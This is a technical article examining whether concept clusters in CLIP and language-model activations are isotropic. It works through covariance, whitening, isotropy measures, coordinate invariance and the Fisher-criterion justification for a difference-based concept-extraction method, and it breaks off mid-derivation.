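# Are concepts in CLIP and language-model activations isotropic? The assumption, its tests and its consequences

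## Activations, concept directions and the shape of a cloud of points

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a series of long lists of numbers and computes its output from the last one. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks have learned, search these lists for attributes that people understand, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a review is favourable. Many of their methods treat each list as a point in space and each attribute, or concept, as a direction in that space. The simplest of these methods work best when the examples of a concept are isotropic, meaning that they scatter around their average by the same amount in every direction.

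*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, December 2025) states the condition explicitly as an assumption behind its method, which takes differences between activations as concepts. Whether language models and CLIP, which links images to text, meet the condition is an empirical question.

### Activations in CLIP and in language models

An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes at a given layer for an input or one piece of it. A vector of 768 numbers marks a point in 768-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a map.

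CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each step, they compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs in each batch. As a result, a photograph of a dog and a caption about a dog have vectors that are close together in a shared space.

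Researchers can take activations from CLIP at more than one stage. Each encoder is a stack of layers, and CLIP processes the top layer's output further before comparing images with text. For text, Radford and colleagues take the top layer's vector at the marker that ends the caption, normalise it and pass it through a linear projection into the shared space. The image encoder has its own projection, and a last step rescales every image and text vector to length 1. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives the size of the resulting vector as 512 numbers for ViT-B/32 and 768 for the larger ViT-L/14. Cornet and colleagues work one stage earlier, with the 768 numbers that leave the last layer of the image encoder in ViT-B/16. A cloud of activations that is round at that stage may not be round later, because a projection can stretch some directions and flatten others, and rescaling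 removes all differences in length.

Language models produce many more activations per input. A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then computes an update to each token's vector and adds it on. Most current models are transformers, in which a layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

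h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ for the sum of the first two terms. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens leaves 1,920 residual-stream vectors behind, one per token per layer. Anyone who speaks of "the activation" of a sentence has already picked a layer and a token, or an average over tokens.

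Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate, such as the 300th, to represent a particular concept.

### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. Their examples include "a dog" and "the colour red", though they allow for concepts that have no name in any human language. Researchers can find some concepts in a single neuron, meaning a single coordinate of some layer. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers moved on to directions, which combine many coordinates.

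In 2013 researchers noticed that in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding the same vector to different words seemed to change their gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how this observation grew into the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions. It counts 612 papers that used the claim's name by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the claim, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction can't capture. The weak version has plenty of support, but the evidence comes from particular cases. In one experiment the survey recounts,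 linear classifiers applied to a small model trained on Othello game records distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. Testing a claim about a concept direction therefore requires specifying the model, layer, concept and dataset.

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that stands for a human-understandable attribute. Projecting an activation onto this direction, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, gives a single number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this number as a measure of how salient the concept is in the input, so a large projection onto a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction means that the input strongly concerns the bridge. Adding the same vector to the activations while the model is running can change the model's behaviour.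 This practice is called steering, and Braun (2026) studies it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The isotropy assumption is about detecting concepts, and success at detection does not guarantee success at steering, or the reverse.

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the difference of means. One collects activations for inputs that have the concept and for inputs that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts:

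v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Attributes that are equally common in both groups tend to cancel. If half the photographs with dogs and half of those without were taken outdoors, "outdoors" should contribute little to v. A stricter design uses matched pairs, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines its concept directions from pairs that differ only in the value of one concept. Averaging the differences within such pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two group averages. Both methods use labels and arithmetic and require no fitting.

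Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the dictionary for directions that match a concept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the training objective as the sum of two penalties, one for reconstruction error and one for using many directions.

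### Mean, covariance, eigenvalues and whitening

A difference of means uses only the centres of two groups. Whether the centres are enough depends on how the points are spread around them.

A cloud of points on a sheet of paper can be wide and flat, like a cigar lying on its side. The mean is the cloud's centre. The variance in a given direction measures the cloud's spread as the average squared distance from the mean along that direction. If the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the cloud is three times as wide as it is tall.

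The covariance matrix summarizes all of this in one table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For the flat cigar, the rows are (9, 0) and (0, 1). The zeros mean that a linear rule can't use a point's horizontal position to help predict its vertical position. We can also use the matrix to calculate the variance in any direction. For example, the variance is 5 in the direction halfway between the two axes.

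Tilting the cigar by 45 degrees keeps its shape but changes the covariance matrix, whose rows become (5, 4) and (4, 5). Both coordinates now have variance 5, and they tend to rise and fall together. Someone who looked only at the diagonal entries would wrongly conclude that the cloud spreads equally in both directions. The eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, because they are the variances along the cloud's own axes. Each of these axes is an eigenvector of the matrix, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change the eigenvalues, so they suit a space like the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. A cloud in 768 dimensions has 768 eigenvalues, and it spreads evenly only if they are all equal.

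Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes a chosen covariance matrix equal to the identity, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the level cigar, one subtracts the mean and divides the horizontal coordinate by 3. For the tilted cigar, one first rotates it to align its axes with the coordinate axes, then does the same division and rotates it back. This version is called ZCA whitening, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies it to embedding vectors before measuring bias in them. Many other transformations also produce an identity covariance, because a round cloud stays round when rotated. Of these, ZCA moves the points least, measured by average squared distance.

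Whitening changes the angles between directions. On the sheet with the level cigar, an arrow pointing up and to the right at 45 degrees is at right angles to one pointing down and to the right at 45 degrees. Whitening shrinks the horizontal coordinate to a third, which widens the angle between them to about 143 degrees. Two concept directions can therefore look unrelated before whitening and strongly opposed after it. The result also depends on which activations are used to compute the covariance. Whitening with the covariance of all activations makes the whole cloud round, but does not necessarily make the smaller cloud of dog pictures round.

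### The hypothesis

The isotropy hypothesis concerns the cloud of activations, at a given layer, from all inputs that share one concept. If the hypothesis is true, the cloud has the same variance around its mean in every direction, so it is round rather than elongated. Its covariance matrix is then σ²I, a single number σ² times the identity matrix. The spread of activations across all inputs is a separate question.

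In a paper published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, Cornet and colleagues propose a method that groups differences between the activations of randomly paired inputs and uses the centre of each group as a concept vector. They write that treating such a difference as the best separation between two ideas is equivalent to "assuming isotropic distributions of concepts in activation space".

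Isotropy is an attractive assumption partly because it leaves much less to estimate. A full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and an analyst may have only a few hundred examples of a concept from which to estimate them. Under isotropy, a single variance replaces all of these entries, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate even that to find a direction.

If the assumption fails, a simple method may not return the direction that best detects the concept. Suppose that the inputs with a concept and the inputs without it form two elongated clouds, each with variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that their means lie 3 units apart on each axis. The difference of means points along the diagonal, which gives the two coordinates equal weight. That would be the right choice if both clouds were round. But here the horizontal gap is only one standard deviation,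 so the groups overlap heavily, while the vertical gap is three standard deviations and separates most of the points. A good detector would therefore give the vertical coordinate more weight.

Moderate unevenness may do little harm. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares the difference of means with the direction that best separates two groups by Ronald Fisher's criterion. It argues that the two directions stay strongly correlated as long as the scatter within the groups is "not extremely anisotropic" and the calculation includes a small stabilising term. The eigenvalues of a real concept are unlikely to be exactly equal, so tests need to measure how unequal they are and whether the difference of means lies along directions where the scatter is large.

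## What "isotropic" can mean, and which distribution it describes

Researchers use "isotropic" for at least three properties and apply it to at least four sets of vectors. The assumption behind Cornet and colleagues' method concerns the covariance of the examples of a single concept, so a report that a language model's activations are "highly anisotropic" may have no bearing on it.

### Covariance, symmetry and average cosine

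Cornet and colleagues write their assumption as Σᵢ ∝ Σⱼ ∝ I, where Σᵢ and Σⱼ are the covariance matrices of two clusters of activations. Both matrices are proportional to the identity matrix, so the clusters are round, but one may be wider than the other. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) define isotropy the same way in *IsoScore*. They stress that it depends only on the covariance matrix, so moving a cloud of points does not change how isotropic it is.

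Spherical symmetry is a stronger property, which a distribution has if every rotation about its mean leaves it unchanged. The variance is then the same in every direction, but the converse doesn't hold. Rudman and colleagues give the example of points spread uniformly through a cube. The coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Yet in 768 dimensions the cube extends almost 28 times as far towards its corners as towards the centres of its faces. For normal (Gaussian) distributions the two properties coincide. Cornet and colleagues don't assume normality, and the formula from which they derive their assumption contains only means and covariances, so it would apply equally well to points spread uniformly through a cube or a ball.

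Their method would break down if the whole cloud of activations were spherically symmetric. It weights each difference between two activations by the inverse of the dataset's skewness, or lopsidedness, along that direction. Such a cloud has no skewness in any direction, so the method would divide by zero, apart from sampling noise.

Research on language models often uses "isotropic" in a third sense. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, calls word vectors isotropic if they point uniformly in all directions, and tests this with the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words. An average near 0 counts as isotropic, while an average near 1 means the vectors occupy a narrow cone. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes average cosine similarity as the most common measure of isotropy, but explains that it fails because it depends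 on where the mean of the vectors is and can be 0 for a cloud of any shape.

A short calculation shows why. Take two vectors at random from a cloud with mean μ. Their average dot product is |μ|², the squared length of the mean. The average squared length of a single vector is |μ|² plus the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the vectors all have similar lengths, then

average cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + total variance).

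The way the variance is divided among the directions doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose a cloud of points in 768 dimensions has uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 3 and variance 1. The covariance matrix is the identity, so the cloud spreads equally in every direction around its mean. But |μ|² is 9 × 768 and the total variance is 768, so the average cosine between points is about 0.9, and anyone relying on that measure would call the cloud a narrow cone.

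Average cosine can just as easily make an anisotropic cloud look isotropic. For example, a normal cloud centred at the origin could have a variance of 1,000,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 767. Most of its vectors point almost exactly along the long axis, in one direction or the other, so the cosine of a random pair is usually close to 1 or −1. These two cases are equally common, so the average is 0. An isotropic cloud centred at the origin has the same average, but the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are all equal, while here the largest is a million times the smallest.

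Rudman and colleagues ran tests of this kind on artificial data, sampling two-dimensional normal clouds centred at the origin whose variance along one axis was 1, 3 or 75 times the variance along the other. By average cosine, all three were maximally isotropic. Their own measure, IsoScore, is based on how far the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are from being equal. It simplifies to a rescaled participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance, and for the three clouds it is 2, 1.6 and 1.03.

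*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still often use the older measure of isotropy, average cosine, and reports it separately from IsoScore. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* defines isotropy by the covariance matrix but illustrates GPT-2's anisotropy with an average cosine of 0.997, which falls to nearly zero after ZCA whitening. Whitening starts by subtracting the mean, which alone would bring the average cosine close to zero, however uneven the remaining spread.

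The average cosine is irrelevant to a method built on differences between activations. Adding the same vector to every activation can raise the average cosine from 0 to 0.9, but subtracting one activation from another cancels the added vector.

### The four sets of vectors

Most published measurements describe the whole cloud, meaning the activations from all the inputs in a dataset. One reason is that measuring only the examples of one concept requires labels or some substitute for them.

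Cornet and colleagues' method starts from a third set, the differences between randomly paired activations. If x and y are independent draws from a cloud with covariance matrix T, then x − y has mean zero and covariance 2T, because subtracting independent quantities still adds their variances. The cloud of differences therefore has the same shape as the whole cloud, with twice the variance. (The method also reverses any difference that has negative skewness, which shifts the mean of the differences but doesn't change their mean square in each direction.) Finding that random differences were elongated would show only that the whole cloud was elongated. Differences between two random pictures of dogs would be more informative, since their covariance is twice that of the dog cloud.

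The fourth set is the concept vectors that a method returns. Cornet and colleagues extract 6,144 of them from 768-dimensional activations and measure their diversity by effective rank, another count of the directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For CLIP's activations on a dataset of paintings, the effective rank was 17.9 when they clustered the differences without skewness weights and 124.4 with them. The activations were the same both times, so the increase came from the extraction procedure. A diverse set of concept vectors is useful, but it is not evidence that the examples of each concept form a round cloud.

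### How round concepts make an elongated cloud

The covariance of the whole cloud and the covariances within concepts are connected by an identity, the law of total covariance. If every input belongs to exactly one concept, then

T = W + B.

Here T is the covariance of the whole cloud. W is the average of the within-concept covariances, weighted by each concept's share of the inputs, and B is the covariance of the concept means, weighted the same way. The identity holds because an activation's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two differences, the concept mean minus the overall mean and the activation minus the concept mean. The second averages to zero within each concept, so the two are uncorrelated and their covariances add.

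Suppose five equally common concepts in 768 dimensions are each perfectly round, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means lie on one line at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The means have a variance of 200 along the line and none in any other direction, so the whole cloud has a variance of 201 along the line and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Its participation ratio is about 23, against 768 for each concept. Measuring only the whole cloud would therefore suggest severe anisotropy, even though each concept is exactly isotropic.

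The same effect occurs when the means don't lie on a line. The means of K concepts can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions. One of Cornet and colleagues' datasets has 100 classes of images, so B has at most 99 eigenvalues above zero. If the average within-class covariance were round, the whole cloud would have the same low variance in at least 669 of its 768 directions and a higher variance in some of the others. So when there are fewer concepts than dimensions, isotropic concepts make the whole cloud anisotropic, unless all the concept means coincide.

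The same identity shows why a round whole cloud is no evidence that the concepts within it are round. Suppose two equally common concepts have means at −0.9 and 0.9 on the horizontal axis, and the whole cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, perhaps after whitening. The means account for 0.81 of the horizontal variance, which leaves 0.19 within the concepts, compared with 1 vertically. If whitening made the whole cloud round, it squeezed the concepts along the direction that separates them.

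Measurements of the whole cloud can still put a limit on the hypothesis. B can't be negative in any direction, so in every direction the average variance within concepts is at most the variance of the whole cloud. If every concept is isotropic, this average is the same in all directions and can't exceed the smallest eigenvalue of T. If that eigenvalue is a thousandth of the average eigenvalue, variation within concepts can account for at most a thousandth of the total variance, and the examples of each concept would have to be almost identical compared with the distances between concepts. Very small eigenvalues of T therefore make the hypothesis hard to believe, although large ones are compatible with it. This argument requires that the small eigenvalues are real and don't result from having too few examples.

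Averaging across concepts can also hide the shape of each one. If one concept has variances of 9 and 1 along the two axes and another, equally common, has 1 and 9, the average variance is 5 along both axes, so W is isotropic although neither concept is.

Concepts also contain other concepts. Pictures of dogs divide into breeds, and by the law of total covariance, the covariance of the dog cloud is the average covariance within breeds plus the covariance of the breed means. If each breed forms a round cloud and the breeds have different means, the dog cloud is elongated, unless there are at least 769 breeds whose means happen to be spread evenly in all 768 dimensions. Exact isotropy is therefore very unlikely to hold both for breeds and for dogs in general. Cornet and colleagues want their method to find concepts at different semantic levels, so their assumption can be at best an approximation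 for some of these concepts, and anyone testing it has to specify the level.

### The choice of coordinates

Whether a cloud is round also depends on the coordinates. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for that token. If the activation is (3, 1) and a token's output vector is (2, 1), the score is 7. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first coordinate of every output vector, these become (6, 1) and (1, 1). The score is still 7, and the model's predictions are unchanged. But a concept that had a variance of 1 in both coordinates now has a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second.

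Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the general argument. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix M leaves all the dot products with the output vectors unchanged, provided the output vectors are changed to match. A within-concept covariance S then becomes MSMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. A suitable M can give a round cloud any elongated shape, or make an elongated cloud round if it has some variance in every direction. The training objective depends only on the model's probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that it doesn't determine one correct way to measure angles and lengths. They propose using the causal inner product, which they choose because it places concepts that can vary independently at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large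 Language Models* (2026) builds on the same invariance.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrates the effect on two small image-classification networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on small photographs. Cain multiplied the activations that feed the final classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the classifier's weights to cancel the change, so every prediction stayed the same. The cosine between two activations still changed by 0.13 on average in the digit network and by 0.05 in the photograph network. In both networks, about two of an activation's ten nearest neighbours changed.

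Cain treats whitening as one way to fix the coordinates by convention. But the matrix Cain whitens is the average outer product of each activation with itself, without subtracting the mean, so a large mean counts as spread. For the round cloud with a mean of 3 in every coordinate, this matrix has one eigenvalue of 6,913 and 767 eigenvalues of 1.

How freely one can change coordinates without changing what the model computes depends on where in the network one reads the activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider queries and keys, the vectors that the attention part of a transformer compares to decide how much information to move between tokens. In standard attention, a change to the keys can cancel any invertible linear change to the queries, so the shape of a cloud of keys is not a property of the function that the model computes.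 These changes leave the residual stream as it was. Yao and colleagues also work out that any invertible linear change preserves the number of dimensions a cloud occupies, but only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling preserve the participation ratio, the effective rank and the angles between directions.

Inside the residual stream, normalisation layers remove most of the freedom to stretch the space. A typical normalisation layer divides each vector by a multiple of its Euclidean length. Rotating a vector preserves this length, but stretching the space along one axis changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The weights that follow can't in general undo this, because they are the same for every input. Euclidean length therefore has a special role here. The freedom to stretch returns after the last normalisation, where Park and colleagues' argument applies.

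In CLIP too, the effect of stretching the activations depends on where they are taken. Cornet and colleagues use activations from before the final normalisation, so stretching them would generally change CLIP's output. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that CLIP's training objective scales the vectors in the shared space of images and text to length 1. Stretching the axes of that space would change those lengths, so training does not leave the scale of each axis open, as it would with plain dot products. However, one can still stretch the activations between the final normalisation and the projection into the shared space, and adjust the projection to undo the change.

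Training may favour certain coordinates even where the architecture does not. Stretching the activations and adjusting the weights to compensate changes both the steps gradient descent takes and the usual penalty on large weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales its steps separately for each weight, so even a rotation can change the course of training. Training is therefore more likely to produce some versions of a model than others, even when they all make the same predictions.

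It is less clear that the version it finds reflects anything about concepts. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models simple enough to solve exactly. Depending on the penalty on the weights, the cosines between the learned vectors were either not unique or determined by the penalty itself. Bouhsine, who defends cosine similarity for models like CLIP, agrees that without normalisation in the objective, the scaling is an accidental result of the optimiser and the penalty. Cain adds that training moves activations more easily in some directions than in others, so an elongated cloud may partly reflect how the network learned.

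The original coordinates are still the right ones for judging Cornet and colleagues' method, because it groups differences by their Euclidean distance in those coordinates, and stretching an axis would change the groups. Whether the method's assumption holds for a given trained model is a factual question, even if another model with the same predictions would give a different answer. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who attributes such a geometric property to more than one trained network has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. A measurement on a single model is therefore not enough to show that language models in general represent concepts isotropically.

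### A version that survives a change of coordinates

A weaker hypothesis doesn't depend on the coordinates at all. Suppose that the covariance of each concept k is a multiple of one common matrix:

Sₖ = sₖC,

where the number sₖ sets the size of concept k's cloud and the matrix C sets the shape that all the concepts share. After a change of coordinates M, the covariance of concept k is sₖ(MCMᵀ). The common matrix is different, but the concepts still share it. If C has some variance in every direction, one can choose M to whiten it, and every concept becomes round at once. The common-shape hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that some linear change of coordinates makes all the concepts isotropic.

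Isotropy in the original coordinates is the special case of the common-shape hypothesis in which C is the identity matrix. Homoscedasticity is another special case, in which the numbers sₖ are equal, so all the concepts have the same covariance. Cornet and colleagues list homoscedasticity as an extra assumption of linear discriminant analysis, the supervised method they compare with their own.

The assumption that a single linear change of coordinates makes every concept's cloud round is a claim about how concepts compare, because whitening can make any one cloud round. Suppose that one concept has variances of 9 and 1 along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another has 18 and 2. The second has twice the variance of the first in each direction, so dividing the horizontal coordinate by 3 makes both clouds round. If the second concept had variances of 1 and 9 instead, they would be 1/9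 and 9 times those of the first. Because these ratios differ, no linear change of coordinates could make both clouds round.

In general, two concepts with covariances S₁ and S₂ have the same shape exactly when all the eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ are equal. These eigenvalues correspond to the two ratios in the example. A change of coordinates does not change them, so two researchers who used different coordinates would get the same answer.

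Nested concepts are a problem here too. If all breeds of dog share a shape, the dog cloud will usually have a different one, because it also includes the spread of the breed means. But for concepts at the same level, the test distinguishes two ways isotropy can fail. If the concepts are all elongated in the same way, a single whitening matrix, estimated from the scatter within concepts, can correct all of them. If they are elongated in different ways, no choice of coordinates makes all of them isotropic.

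## Why treating a difference between activations as a concept assumes isotropy

Cornet and colleagues propose a method that relies on isotropy instead of estimating a covariance matrix. They rely on it both when they argue that a difference between two activations is a good direction for a concept and when they use Euclidean distance to decide which differences are similar.

### How the method works

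Cornet and colleagues start from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's view that concepts arise from differences rather than from a universal essence. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct activations, so its dictionary must account for as much of their variance as it can. Their method drops that requirement and looks only for differences between activations that recur across many pairs of inputs.

It starts with the activations of N inputs at one layer and draws N random pairs, so that each input appears once as the first member of a pair and once as the second. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives N differences. (Using every possible pair would take about N² subtractions, which is too many for a large dataset.)

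The next step is to project the whole dataset onto each difference and compute the skewness of the resulting numbers, which is their average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of their standard deviation. Skewness is large and positive when most inputs have similar projections and a few have much higher ones. If a fraction p of the inputs project to 1 and the rest to 0, for example, the skewness is

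(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)),

which is 9.8 when p is 1%, 2.7 when it is 10% and 0 when it is 50%. High skewness is therefore typical of directions that pick out something rare. The method reverses any difference with negative skewness, so "dog minus guitar" and "guitar minus dog" can end up in the same group.

The method then groups the differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with k provisional centres, called centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats these steps until little changes. Cornet and colleagues modify the distance between a difference d and a centroid C to

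‖C − d‖ / skewness(d).

Dividing by the skewness doesn't affect which centroid is nearest to d, because the same number divides d's distance to every centroid. It matters only when the algorithm recomputes a centroid as a weighted average, where a difference with a skewness of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one with a skewness of 1. The weights are meant to make the clusters more diverse, because without them a few highly skewed directions dominate and produce many near-duplicates. The weights have no upper limit, so the differences with skewness closest to zero count most, although their signs are also the least certain.

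The final centroids are the concept vectors. The user has to choose only one number, k, which Cornet and colleagues set to 6,144 in their main experiments, eight times the number of dimensions. With this k and 50,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the clusters are small, containing about eight differences on average.

### Fisher's criterion

Cornet and colleagues justify the use of differences with discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Fisher's problem was to find the direction that best separates two groups, A and B, with means μ_A and μ_B and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B. A good direction c should put the projected means far apart compared with the scatter of the projected points around them. Fisher's criterion measures this as

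J(c) = (c · δ)² / (cᵀQc),

where δ = μ_A − μ_B is the difference of means and Q = Σ_A + Σ_B is the sum of the two within-group covariances. The direction with the highest J is

c ∝ Q⁻¹δ.

Whitening the space, so that Q becomes the identity, shows why. The denominator is then the squared length of the direction, so J depends only on the angle between the direction and the difference between the means, and is highest when the two are parallel. Converting that direction back to the original coordinates gives Q⁻¹δ.

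The two elongated clouds described earlier each have variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and their means are 3 units apart on each axis. Q therefore has 18 and 2 on its diagonal. Fisher's direction is (3/18, 3/2), which is proportional to (1, 9), so it gives the vertical coordinate nine times the weight of the horizontal one.

Cornet and colleagues point out that this formula requires neither normal distributions nor equal covariances. That is correct if "best" means the highest J, but Q⁻¹δ may not make the fewest classification errors. A few extreme outliers in one group can greatly increase the variance along a direction and so lower J, even if a threshold on that direction separates the groups perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis makes stronger assumptions when it is used as a classifier. In *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a guide for the software package scikit-learn,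 each class has a normal distribution. If the classes also share a covariance matrix, the optimal classifier uses Fisher's direction.

### From Fisher's direction to a plain difference

The derivation reduces Q⁻¹δ to a difference between activations in three steps. It replaces the means of two clusters with two activations, xᵢ and xⱼ. It approximates the clusters' covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores correlations between coordinates. It then assumes that both matrices are multiples of the identity. Multiplying xᵢ − xⱼ by Q⁻¹ now changes only its length, so the best direction is xᵢ − xⱼ.

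Even if isotropy holds exactly, the difference between two single activations can be a poor estimate of the difference between means. For example, two round clusters in 768 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 10 units apart. A threshold halfway between the means is five standard deviations from each, so it would separate almost every point. Yet a typical member lies about 28 units from its own mean, because small deviations in 768 dimensions add up. Subtracting a member of one cluster from a member of the other therefore gives the true gap of 10 units plus random noise about 39 units long. The cosine between this difference and the difference of means is only about 0.25, an angle of 76 degrees.

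Averaging eight independent differences between the same two clusters would reduce the noise and raise the cosine to about 0.59, and averaging 50 would raise it to about 0.87. Finding a good direction therefore depends mostly on the clustering step, which the derivation does not cover because it deals with one pair at a time. In practice, averaging will probably help less than these figures suggest, because k-means groups differences that are already close to each other, so their noise is partly shared. There are also few suitable differences to average. The 100 ImageNet classes in these experiments form 4,950 pairs, so 50,000 random differences provide only about ten for each pair.

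The derivation also doesn't make clear what its clusters are. Cornet and colleagues imagine one centred on each activation, and in an appendix they estimate a cluster's covariance from the activation's 50 nearest neighbours. Those neighbours may not all share a concept, and they are only a small fraction of the activations for any concept that occurs often. Their covariance can therefore differ from the covariance within a concept, which is the one that matters for detecting a labelled attribute such as "dog".

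Cornet and colleagues cite Ahdesmäki and Strimmer (2009), *Feature selection in omics prediction problems using cat scores*, for the diagonal approximation. That paper is about classifying patients from genetic data, and one of its datasets has measurements of 6,033 genes for only 102 people, too few to estimate some 18 million distinct covariances reliably. Ahdesmäki and Strimmer call setting all correlations to zero a "rather radical, yet highly effective" way to stabilise the estimate in such cases. This is a reason to use a simple estimate when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that the correlations are absent. They add that correlation can't easily be ignored in many biological datasets, and their own method keeps it.

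Another difference is that each gene is a meaningful unit, whereas the choice of axes in a residual stream is largely arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues explained. Whether a covariance matrix is diagonal depends on the axes. For the cigar tilted at 45 degrees, dropping the correlation leaves the covariance matrix of a round cloud.

The same thing happens in high dimensions. If a cloud's axes are randomly oriented, each coordinate mixes many of them, so its variance is close to the average eigenvalue. A cloud with a participation ratio of 100 in 768 dimensions is far from round, but after a random rotation, the variances of its coordinates would typically differ from their average by only about 13%. An analyst who kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix would discard almost all the evidence of anisotropy and conclude that the cloud was nearly isotropic.

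Even an accurate diagonal approximation doesn't justify using a plain difference, because Fisher's formula still divides each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's variance. The level cigars have exactly diagonal covariances, and their best direction is (1, 9) rather than (1, 1). Ahdesmäki and Strimmer keep the separate variances when they drop the correlations. Using a single variance for every coordinate is a further assumption, which Cornet and colleagues acknowledge as the assumption of isotropy.

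### When a plain difference is optimal

Isotropy is sufficient for a plain difference to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. The difference of means δ is Fisher's direction whenever Q⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ. Multiplying both sides by Q shows that this is the same as

Qδ = λδ

for some number λ, so δ has to be an eigenvector of the summed covariance. If the means of the two level cigars differed only horizontally, the horizontal direction would be the best one, even though the clouds are widest that way. A vertical difference would be fine too. The problem arises only when the difference combines directions with unequal variances.

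Clouds with many equal eigenvalues satisfy this condition more easily. Suppose that Q has ten large eigenvalues and 758 equal smaller ones. Any difference at right angles to the ten large axes is an eigenvector, so the plain difference is optimal for that concept even though the clouds are strongly anisotropic. If all 768 eigenvalues are different, the difference must lie exactly along one of the 768 axes, which a randomly chosen difference almost never does.

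The condition also applies to the sum of the two covariances rather than to each of them. If one concept has variances of 1 and 3 along the two axes and another has 3 and 1, the sum has a variance of 4 along both. Neither concept is isotropic, but Q is, so the plain difference between the means is Fisher's direction whatever the means are. Cornet and colleagues require each covariance to be a multiple of the identity, which is stricter than necessary for a single pair of concepts.

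Their stronger requirement makes sense for a method that accepts differences without checking them. The members of two concepts differ from one another in all sorts of directions. If every such difference had to be Fisher's direction, every direction would have to be an eigenvector of Q. All the eigenvalues would then have to be equal, because the sum of two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues is not an eigenvector. Q would therefore be a multiple of the identity.

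With only two concepts, their shapes could still compensate for each other as in the example, but a third concept rules this out. If Σ_A + Σ_B = aI, Σ_A + Σ_C = bI and Σ_B + Σ_C = cI, then adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

Σ_A = ½(a + b − c)I,

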